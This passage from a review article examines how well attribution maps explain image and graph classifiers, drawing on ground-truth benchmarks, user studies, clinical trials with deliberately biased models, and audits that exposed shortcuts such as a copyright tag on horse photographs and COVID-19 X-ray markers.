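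*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses computer-drawn scenes of 3 to 10 simple objects and a network that answers questions about them. For "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the correct region is that sphere. The dataset has 39,761 such questions and 100,000 harder ones that involve several objects. One measure selects the map's highest-valued pixels, as many as the object covers, and calculates the fraction that are inside the object. If the object covers 100 pixels and 60 of the map's top 100 are inside it, the score is 0.6.

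For the harder questions, it's less clear which objects an attribution map should highlight. To count the objects left of a gray cube, a network has to find the cube as well as the objects, so the benchmark provides several outlines based on different assumptions about which objects matter. It also tests ten ways of combining the colour channels and reports the best for each method, which makes the scores somewhat optimistic. It leaves out methods based on random masks, such as RISE, so it can't compare them with white-box methods.

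### Shapes hidden in very small pictures

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, tested white-box methods on XAI-TRIS, a set of 8 by 8 pictures in which a shape of four pixels determines the class. The shape can be brighter than its background, multiply the background's brightness, or appear anywhere in any orientation. In the fourth task, the label depends on whether exactly one of two signals is present, so neither signal means anything alone. The table gives the share of maps whose highest pixel was part of the shape:

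| Task | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Same map for every picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brighter shape | 0.093 | 0.667 | 0.579 | 0.697 | 0.491 |
| Multiplied background | 0.067 | 0.304 | 0.446 | 0.100 | 0.506 |
| Moving shape | 0.052 | 0.774 | 0.764 | 0.973 | 0.098 |
| Exactly one of two signals | 0.048 | 0.208 | 0.326 | 0.202 | 0.497 |

Integrated Gradients was almost perfect on moving shapes and little better than random when the shape multiplied the background. The last column shows a map that averages the squared gradient over the whole training set. This map doesn't explain any individual picture, but it scored highest on two of the four tasks because the signal in those tasks was always in much the same place. Choosing the image centre scores well in the pointing game for a similar reason.

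Katakam blames the result on the noisy gradients that Integrated Gradients adds up along the path from the black baseline. But on the same task its maps did well on the deletion test, with an area of 0.460 against 0.547 for random maps, so the pixels it ranked highest did affect the score. One explanation is that the score for a single picture also depended on the random background, even though the background carries no information about the class. If so, the maps were more faithful than the comparison with the shape suggests, because planting a feature establishes what a network needs for accuracy but not everything that affects its score on one picture.

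### Networks built by hand

The surest way to know what a network uses is to set its weights by hand. *WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026) does this for 14 graph neural networks, each of which detects one group of atoms in a molecule, such as a carbon atom with one hydrogen and a double bond to an oxygen. In these networks, every atom starts with a list of numbers describing it and passes information to its neighbours in each layer. The researchers tested each network on molecules with its group and on more than five million without it, and found no errors.

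They built every network in two versions, which differ only in the final step. Call p the strength with which an atom signals that the group is present. The first version outputs the largest p in the molecule. If only one atom signals, the second outputs min(1, p), so it saturates just as the three-pixel network does. The table gives the average chance that a map ranks an atom in the group above one outside it, where 0.5 is guessing:

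| Method | How it works | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | White-box | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient times input | White-box | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Integrated Gradients | White-box | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Shapley values, sampled | Black-box | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| SubgraphX | Searches for a set of atoms | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| GNNExplainer | Learns a mask for each molecule | 0.534 | 0.536 |
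| PGExplainer | Trains a network to make masks | 0.536 | 0.536 |

Integrated Gradients and the sampled Shapley values beat the two learned-mask methods by a wide margin in both versions. The plain gradient beat them by a wide margin only in the first. Its score fell to exactly 0.5 in the second, because any molecule that contains the group is already in the flat region, so every atom gets zero. Integrated Gradients avoids this by starting from a molecule whose features are all zero.

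In the first version, the gradient's main problem is with molecules that contain the group twice. The maximum passes the signal back to only one copy, while the answer key marks both. This is an error if the map should show every copy that would be enough for detection, but not if it should show only the copy that set the score.

The learned masks scored exactly 0.5 on 13 of the 14 networks. PGExplainer scores each bond using the final activations of the atoms it joins, and in these networks many of the relevant atoms have a final activation of zero. The poor results of these two methods are no evidence against black-box methods, although Matuszek and colleagues call both perturbation-based. PGExplainer uses the network's activations, and learned masks of this kind normally need gradients.

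Integrated Gradients also made mistakes. For one of the 14 groups, about 15% of its maps ranked an atom outside the group too high. The researchers then built another network that made the same predictions on molecules but passed redundant information between neighbouring atoms. Only 7.6% of the maps for this network were perfect. Integrated Gradients is supposed to give identical maps for networks with identical scores. This result doesn't contradict that, because the two networks agree on real molecules but not on the half-faded ones that the method evaluates between the baseline and the real molecule.

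These results are certain for these networks, but they don't show how often trained networks cause the same failures. Matuszek and colleagues warn against treating the scores as a ranking. Molecules are also an unusually easy case for methods that need a baseline. Setting an atom's features to zero here has the same effect as deleting it, whereas a black patch in a photograph can still affect the network's output.

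### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In all of these tests, the researchers know where to look. Several of Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that the maps are much less useful to someone who doesn't, such as a person checking a new classifier for shortcuts.

The maps didn't reliably reveal the less visible alterations. For example, the researchers varied the size of the watermark's lettering while keeping the affected region the same. SHAP marked the watermark better as the lettering became easier to see, while the other methods showed no consistent trend. This matters because people would most like a map to reveal faint artefacts, since they can notice a large watermark without one.

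The maps also often did better on images with a watermark than on images without one. A network can learn to answer "negative" when there is no watermark, and then its evidence is an ordinary-looking patch of background. LIME can hide a watermark and measure the drop in score, but it can't add one to an image that lacks it. An auditor who looked only at negative cases could easily miss the shortcut.

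A correct map can still mislead, because it shows where the evidence is but not which property of it matters. If a network relies on a change in hue that covers the bird in an image, a correct map marks the bird, and anyone who doesn't know about the change will conclude that the network recognizes the species.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before examining the real classifier, developers train other classifiers that are guaranteed to use a known artefact and check that the chosen attribution method finds it. This seems worth the effort, although it only covers artefacts that somebody has thought of.

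### Where the rankings reverse

RISE came first in the pointing game on VGG16 but did poorly on Rao and colleagues' grids. Occlusion, a simpler black-box method, did well on those grids when the photographs were disconnected. Rao and colleagues explain that RISE did poorly because its random masks give credit to any pixel that happens to be visible together with the right ones. They also used 1,000 masks, while Petsiuk and colleagues had used at least 4,000.

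How each test scores the map probably matters too. Suppose RISE masks a grid of four photographs by showing or hiding each one whole, with probability 1/2, and the network's score is 1 when the correct photograph is visible and 0 otherwise. RISE gives the correct photograph 1 and each of the others 0.5, the average score over all masks. The pointing game counts this as a hit because the highest value is in the correct photograph. But that photograph has only 1/2.5 = 40% of the total, a poor result on the grid test. Subtracting the background level of 0.5 would raise its share to 100% without changing the pixels' ranking. Occlusion doesn't have this problem because it gives zero to a photograph with no effect.

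White-box methods change places in the same way. Katakam also trained a classifier to judge whether most objects in the CLEVR-XAI scenes were metal or rubber, and compared its maps with the outlines of all the objects:

| Method | Highest pixel on an object | Overlap with the objects (mean IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.158 | 0.130 |
| Gradient | 0.282 | 0.124 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.290 | 0.109 |
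| SmoothGrad | 0.108 | 0.179 |

Integrated Gradients was best at pointing to the objects and worst at covering them. SmoothGrad was best at covering them but worst at pointing, where it was less accurate than chance. Zhang and colleagues found a similar conflict with Contrastive Excitation Backprop. It beat plain Excitation Backprop in the pointing game, but when they used the maps to draw boxes around the main object, 57.0% of its boxes were wrong, compared with 38.7% for the plain version. A map can point correctly by marking only an object's most distinctive part, but that isn't enough to draw an accurate box around the whole object.

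Changing the network can reverse a ranking of attribution methods even when the test stays the same. In the first version of the WOMBAT networks, the gradient did almost as well as the sampled Shapley values with a small fraction of the computation. In the second version, the gradient was no better than guessing, while the Shapley values did about as well as before, because hiding the group of atoms removes the network's whole score in either version.

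## Evidence from people and audits that used the maps

People usually make attribution maps to help someone judge a network. Researchers can test directly whether the maps help by giving them to some people and not others, setting everyone the same task and comparing the results. These results depend on the reader as well as the map. Someone who can't interpret a faithful map gets no help from it, while even an unfaithful map may help by drawing the eye to the right part of the picture.

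### Judging whether a label is correct

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, asked 320 members of the public to decide whether an ImageNet classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the network's confidence in it. One group saw nothing more, and each of the others saw one kind of explanation. A control group got maps from a program that finds the most eye-catching object in a picture without consulting the classifier. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions:

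| Shown in addition | Everyday categories | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Control map | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

(Extremal perturbation searches for the small set of pixels that keeps the class score highest. Like other learned masks, it needs gradients.)

For everyday categories, people did about equally well with the three kinds of map and best with the three training photographs. For dog breeds, they did significantly worse with extremal perturbation maps or training photographs than with no explanation. These results come from pictures deliberately chosen to be hard, and the network was wrong about two thirds of them.

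Nguyen and colleagues also estimated the results for an ordinary mix of everyday photographs. A rule that accepted any label above a fixed confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence reached 84.8%, and those who also saw a map reached up to 88.8%. People with the control map also beat the rule by several points, so much of the benefit may have come from having the object pointed out, which requires no information about the network.

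The researchers had also planned to test the gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, but dropped them after a pilot because the maps were too noisy to be useful.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 participants each, including some studies on Grad-CAM. In one task, people saw a photograph of a bird and a Grad-CAM map for the network's answer, without the name of the species, and judged whether the answer was right. They accepted 72.4% of the correct answers and 67.2% of the wrong ones. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to find support for what one has been told. That is plausible, but no group did the task without maps, so we can't tell how often people accepted wrong answers because of the maps.

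Another task showed people four Grad-CAM maps for the same photograph, each for a different species, and asked which species was correct. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. People chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the network's own answer was right but only 26.4% when it was wrong, so the maps did not help them correct its mistakes. They could still tell which species the network had picked 53.6% of the time when the network was wrong.

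Participants still valued explanations. On average, they would give them up only for a model that was 6.2% more accurate in a low-risk setting, such as identifying birds, or 10.9% more accurate in a high-risk one, such as driving.

### Predicting what the network will do next

A person who understands a network should be able to predict its answers, including the wrong ones. Ribeiro and colleagues tested something close to this with LIME. They trained a classifier to tell huskies from wolves on photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow, so it learned to detect snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without LIME maps and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow rose from 12 to 25. But everyone saw the same predictions twice, so some students might have noticed the snow on a second look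 even without the maps.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by giving each kind of map to a separate group of about 30 people. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the network's answers and maps, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without maps. The researchers divided each group's accuracy by that of a group that had learned without maps, so a ratio above 1 means the maps helped. In the last round of the husky task, for example, the Grad-CAM group predicted 84.1% of the answers correctly and the group without maps 62.9%, a ratio of 1.34.

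The second task used leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. The third used two species of fox that the network often confused. The table gives the results over all three rounds, with an asterisk where a method was significantly better than no map:

| Map | Access | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control that ignores the network | None | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
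| Gradient | White-box | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | White-box | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | White-box | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | White-box | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | Gray-box | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | Black-box | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |

This is better evidence for attribution maps than the label-checking studies provide. Real maps helped in two of the three tasks, and the control map did not, so people must have learned something about the network. But no method helped with the foxes, and the best method differed between the huskies and the leaves.

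Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed on the foxes because a map that marks a fox's ears doesn't show whether their shape, width or colour matters. In the husky task, location alone was enough because the snow and the dog are in different parts of the image. The researchers tested this idea by measuring how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The maps helped less when the regions were more alike, and the fox regions were very alike. The maps failed on only one task, though, so any other peculiarity of the fox photographs could also explain the result.

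### Three methods, three kinds of verdict

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared LIME, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation. They asked people for their opinions of the maps, measured how well people performed with them, and computed automatic scores for the same maps. The 166 participants were graduates in information or communication technology, and each saw maps from only one method. For each of 12 categories, participants looked at three photographs with maps, estimated how often the network classified that category correctly, and predicted whether it would be right about each of six more photographs.

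| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in estimating accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Satisfaction (out of 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |

Grad-CAM users estimated the network's accuracy significantly better than the other two groups. They also predicted single answers better than LIME users did, but not significantly better than guided backpropagation users. Satisfaction and trust didn't differ significantly between the groups, so those ratings would not have shown which map helped most.

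The advantage is small, and part of it may come from the display. Grad-CAM's colours lay over a clearly visible photograph, while LIME's photograph was faint and guided backpropagation had no photograph behind it. The study also had no group that worked without maps, so it can't show that any of the methods helped. Random guessing would get 50% of predictions wrong, and even the Grad-CAM group got 37% wrong.

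Guided backpropagation did best on four of the seven automatic scores. Kares and colleagues therefore suggest that it may suit regulatory audits, where faithfulness matters most, although they call the evidence inconclusive. The method would be a poor choice for audits, because its maps hardly changed when researchers scrambled a network's weights, and on ordinary classifiers the maps look nearly the same for every class.

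### Automatic scores and usefulness

No automatic score has yet reliably predicted which maps help people, so researchers still need to recruit hundreds of participants to find out. Nguyen and colleagues compared users' accuracy with three scores that measure how well a map covers the labelled object, including the pointing game. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on everyday categories, and between −0.12 and 0.07 in all other cases. HIVE likewise found almost no relation between such scores and people's confidence in a prediction.

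These scores measure plausibility, so their failure is not very surprising. The deletion test is supposed to measure faithfulness, but it did no better when Colin and colleagues used it to compare methods. Some of the least useful methods had among the best deletion scores, and the overall relation between score and usefulness was weak and, if anything, negative. Kares and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since guided backpropagation scored best on the deletion test but Grad-CAM helped users most.

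Within a single method, Kares and colleagues did find that guided backpropagation and LIME users judged the network better in categories where the maps had better deletion scores. This evidence is weaker than the number of participants suggests, because each method's deletion score took only 12 values, one per category, and the analysis didn't account for some categories being easier to judge than others. For several other scores, the relationship was reversed. For example, Grad-CAM and LIME users did better where the maps were less stable.

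Faithfulness still matters, but a faithful map can be too complicated to read or can leave out what the reader needs, so a good deletion score is no evidence that a map will help anyone. User satisfaction is also no evidence that a map is faithful.

The same experiments offer the most direct comparison of white-box and black-box maps when people use them, and neither family came out ahead. Occlusion came second to Grad-CAM in the husky task, just ahead of SmoothGrad, but was not significantly better than no map in the leaf task. LIME and guided backpropagation did not differ significantly in Kares and colleagues' study. The most consistent result is a modest lead for Grad-CAM, whose maps are coarse but easy to read.

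Petsiuk and colleagues ran a small test of a black-box method, D-RISE, by itself. They showed 32 people pairs of D-RISE maps from two object detectors, one much more accurate than the other, for 242 objects that both had detected correctly. People preferred the better detector's map in 50.2% of the answers and the worse detector's map in 27.4%. Viewers could therefore get a hint of which detector was better, but only by judging which map looked more sensible.

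### Doctors and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomized study by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), is the most direct clinical test of whether maps protect people from a faulty model. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause in each case. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, 226 clinicians saw a model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. The explanations were heat maps laid over the X-ray.

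Each clinician read nine cases, six of them with a model's predictions. Some of these came from a standard model and some from a deliberately biased one. One biased model, for example, tied pneumonia to an age of 80 or more. Without any model, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how much this changed, in percentage points:

| | Predictions only | Predictions and maps |
|---|---|---|
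| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Clinicians who had a model and maps scored 4.4 points higher than clinicians who had neither. Summaries of the study often quote this gain, but the maps account for at most 1.5 points of it. With the biased model, the maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The clinicians had a hard task because a map can't mark a patient's age, only the parts of the X-ray that vary with age, such as the bones. To discover the bias and act on it, a clinician would have had to notice that the highlights were in an odd place, work out why, and then overrule the model, all from a few cases. Jabbour and colleagues tested the maps in something like ordinary use and found that they did not safeguard against the bias.

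### Other clinical studies

In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which medical staff assessed explanations of image-based models. Thirty-seven of the studies used attribution methods. Among the studies that measured each outcome directly, 76% found that explanations were understandable, 73% that they increased trust and 68% that they improved decisions.

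The last figure overstates how much the explanations helped. The studies counted as positive include a 2024 experiment by Jin and colleagues, in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. Most of the improvement came from the prediction, and the further gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. When the map led a surgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

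Other well-conducted studies in the review found no benefit or some harm. In 2020, Carlile and colleagues deployed a COVID-19 model with Grad-CAM maps in an emergency department, and the 45 participating physicians did not change their diagnoses. In 2025, Rezaeian and colleagues gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of a breast cancer model, from a confidence score up to maps of the tumour's location. The clinicians were less accurate with the detailed explanations than with the simplest one, and found them harder to understand.

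Some results are positive. A 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, which used Grad-CAM to help grade narrowed neck arteries on ultrasound, reported significantly better diagnoses at three centres. Such a gain is evidence for the maps only if a comparison group sees the predictions without them. Buijing and Sent's 2025 study of melanoma detection measured trust instead and found that it varied considerably between explanation methods.

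Safety has received the least attention. Only six of the 51 studies set out to test whether explanations stop clinicians from following a wrong prediction. Two found that explanations did this, one by presenting arguments for and against a diagnosis and the other by presenting similar past cases. Neither relied on a heat map. A third, by Bergomi and colleagues (2025), reported that ten clinicians followed the model 86% of the time. Ud Din and colleagues give this figure in one place for deliberately wrong predictions and in another for predictions in general. The second reading would be much less alarming.

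A larger experiment falls outside the review's count because people designed its maps by hand instead of generating them from a network. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) had 92 radiologists make 2,760 decisions about mammograms, with suggestions that were sometimes wrong. Heat maps did not reduce the radiologists' reliance on the wrong suggestions, with or without added numerical details. Technical flaws in an attribution method can't explain this result, because the experiment didn't use one. A highlighted area may make a suggestion look better supported. In a 2024 eye-tracking study by Nagendran and colleagues, physicians spent no more time looking at the explanations when the advice was unsafe.

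The review concludes that explanations based on examples or medical concepts look more promising than heat maps. That may be right, but the evidence is thin. The strongest study in the review, by Mertes and colleagues (2022), compared LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) with counterfactuals, which are altered images that the model classifies differently. The counterfactuals did better on trust, understanding and satisfaction, but the 118 participants were not medical experts. The median study in the review had only ten evaluators.

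### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

Maps have nevertheless exposed serious faults. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019), Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC photographs. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around it.) They had adapted LRP to this model, a Fisher vector classifier, which is an older design and not a neural network. It recognized horses well on the standard test.

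About one in five of the horse photographs carried a copyright tag from the same source, and the LRP maps for these photographs were brightest on the tag. The test photographs had the tag too, so the classifier's reliance on it couldn't be detected from the accuracy figures.

The researchers confirmed the finding by editing pictures. The classifier no longer recognized a horse in a photograph once they removed the tag, and it labeled a car as a horse when they pasted the tag onto the car's photograph. The second edit is especially convincing because damage to a picture can lower a class score for many reasons, but is unlikely to make the classifier label a car as a horse.

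A single map would have been much less informative. On a photograph without the tag, it would have shown other evidence, such as the horse and its rider. If one photograph in five has the tag, checking five random maps leaves a 33% chance of missing it (0.8⁵), and checking 20 leaves about a 1% chance. Even a map that marked the tag would not have shown whether the tag was decisive or only a minor influence.

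Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed a way to examine all the maps for a class at once. Software shrinks the maps to a common size and groups them by similarity, and a person looks at a few from each group. The groups of horse maps reflected different strategies: one relied on a horse with a rider, others on the tag, and another on fences and similar surroundings. An unusual strategy forms its own group, so it stands out even if most of the maps look sensible.

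Petsiuk and colleagues applied the same idea to D-RISE maps of object detectors trained on COCO and found no such anomaly. They learned more by averaging the maps for each category. The average map for "sink" was bright above the sink, which led them to realize that the annotators had not counted the tap as part of it. Averaging also revealed a coloured dot they had placed next to every fire hydrant in the training pictures.

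### COVID-19 detectors and markers outside the lungs

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with near-perfect accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee tested such systems in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). The training X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19 had generally come from different sources, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the diagnosis. Networks that the researchers trained in the same way did very well on new X-rays from the same sources but much worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

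To find out what the networks were using, the researchers made maps with expected gradients, the version of Integrated Gradients that uses training images as baselines. The maps highlighted parts of the lungs, but often also the edges of the image and the letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark left or right. Hospitals use different letter styles, so a letter can reveal where an X-ray was taken.

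The maps alone could be read in two ways. A sceptic would have noticed the letters, while someone who expected the network to work could have pointed to the highlights in the lungs and dismissed the rest as the usual speckle of gradient maps. The researchers used other methods to determine which reading was right. They trained a second network to alter X-rays to resemble those of the opposite diagnosis, and it changed the letters and the edges as well as the lungs. They also swapped the letters between X-rays by hand, which shifted the detector's output.

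Tests at other hospitals had already shown that something was wrong, but had not identified the cause. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a detector can pass such a test and still rely on a shortcut, because the same shortcut may exist at the new hospital. The map and the external test therefore served different purposes, and neither could have replaced the edited X-rays.

### Why the audits succeeded

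In both audits, the researchers looked at many maps, formed a definite suspicion and changed the picture to test it. The participants in most of the user studies did none of this. This suggests that the procedure around the maps matters more than the maps themselves, and the cases above allow a rough check:

| Case | Maps seen together | Evidence in a distinct place | Reader could edit the picture | Did the maps help? |
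|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse tag | Many | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 markers | Many | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Huskies and wolves | 15 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Leaves | 15 | Partly | No | Somewhat |
| Foxes | 15 | No | No | No |
| Checking dog labels | One at a time | No | No | No |
| Biased diagnosis model | One at a time | No | No | Hardly |

The difference that best matches the results is whether the evidence had its own location in the image. A map can mark a tag, a letter or a patch of snow, but the shape of a fox's ear or the age of a patient has no separate location, so no number of maps would have made it visible. Seeing many maps together isn't enough, since the fox group saw as many as the husky group and learned nothing. Editing the picture isn't always necessary, since the husky group learned to predict the classifier without it, although they could check their ideas against the network's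 answers.

In the audits, editing the picture confirmed what the researchers suspected from the map, and the test was valid whether or not the map was faithful. If LRP had marked the tag by mistake, pasting it onto the car would have had no effect, and the researchers would have dropped the idea that the network relied on the tag.

The comparison is limited because the conditions overlap and none of these studies varied them one at a time. Besides following different procedures, Colin and colleagues' participants spent five to eight minutes on the task for $1.40, while the auditors were specialists with as much time as they needed. Successful audits are also more likely to be published than unsuccessful ones, so we can't tell from the two famous cases how often an audit with maps finds a real fault. To measure that, someone would have to give auditors a set of networks, some with hidden faults,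 and let all of them see the pictures but only half use maps. The group without maps is needed because a person who scrolled through the horse photographs might have noticed the copyright tag anyway.
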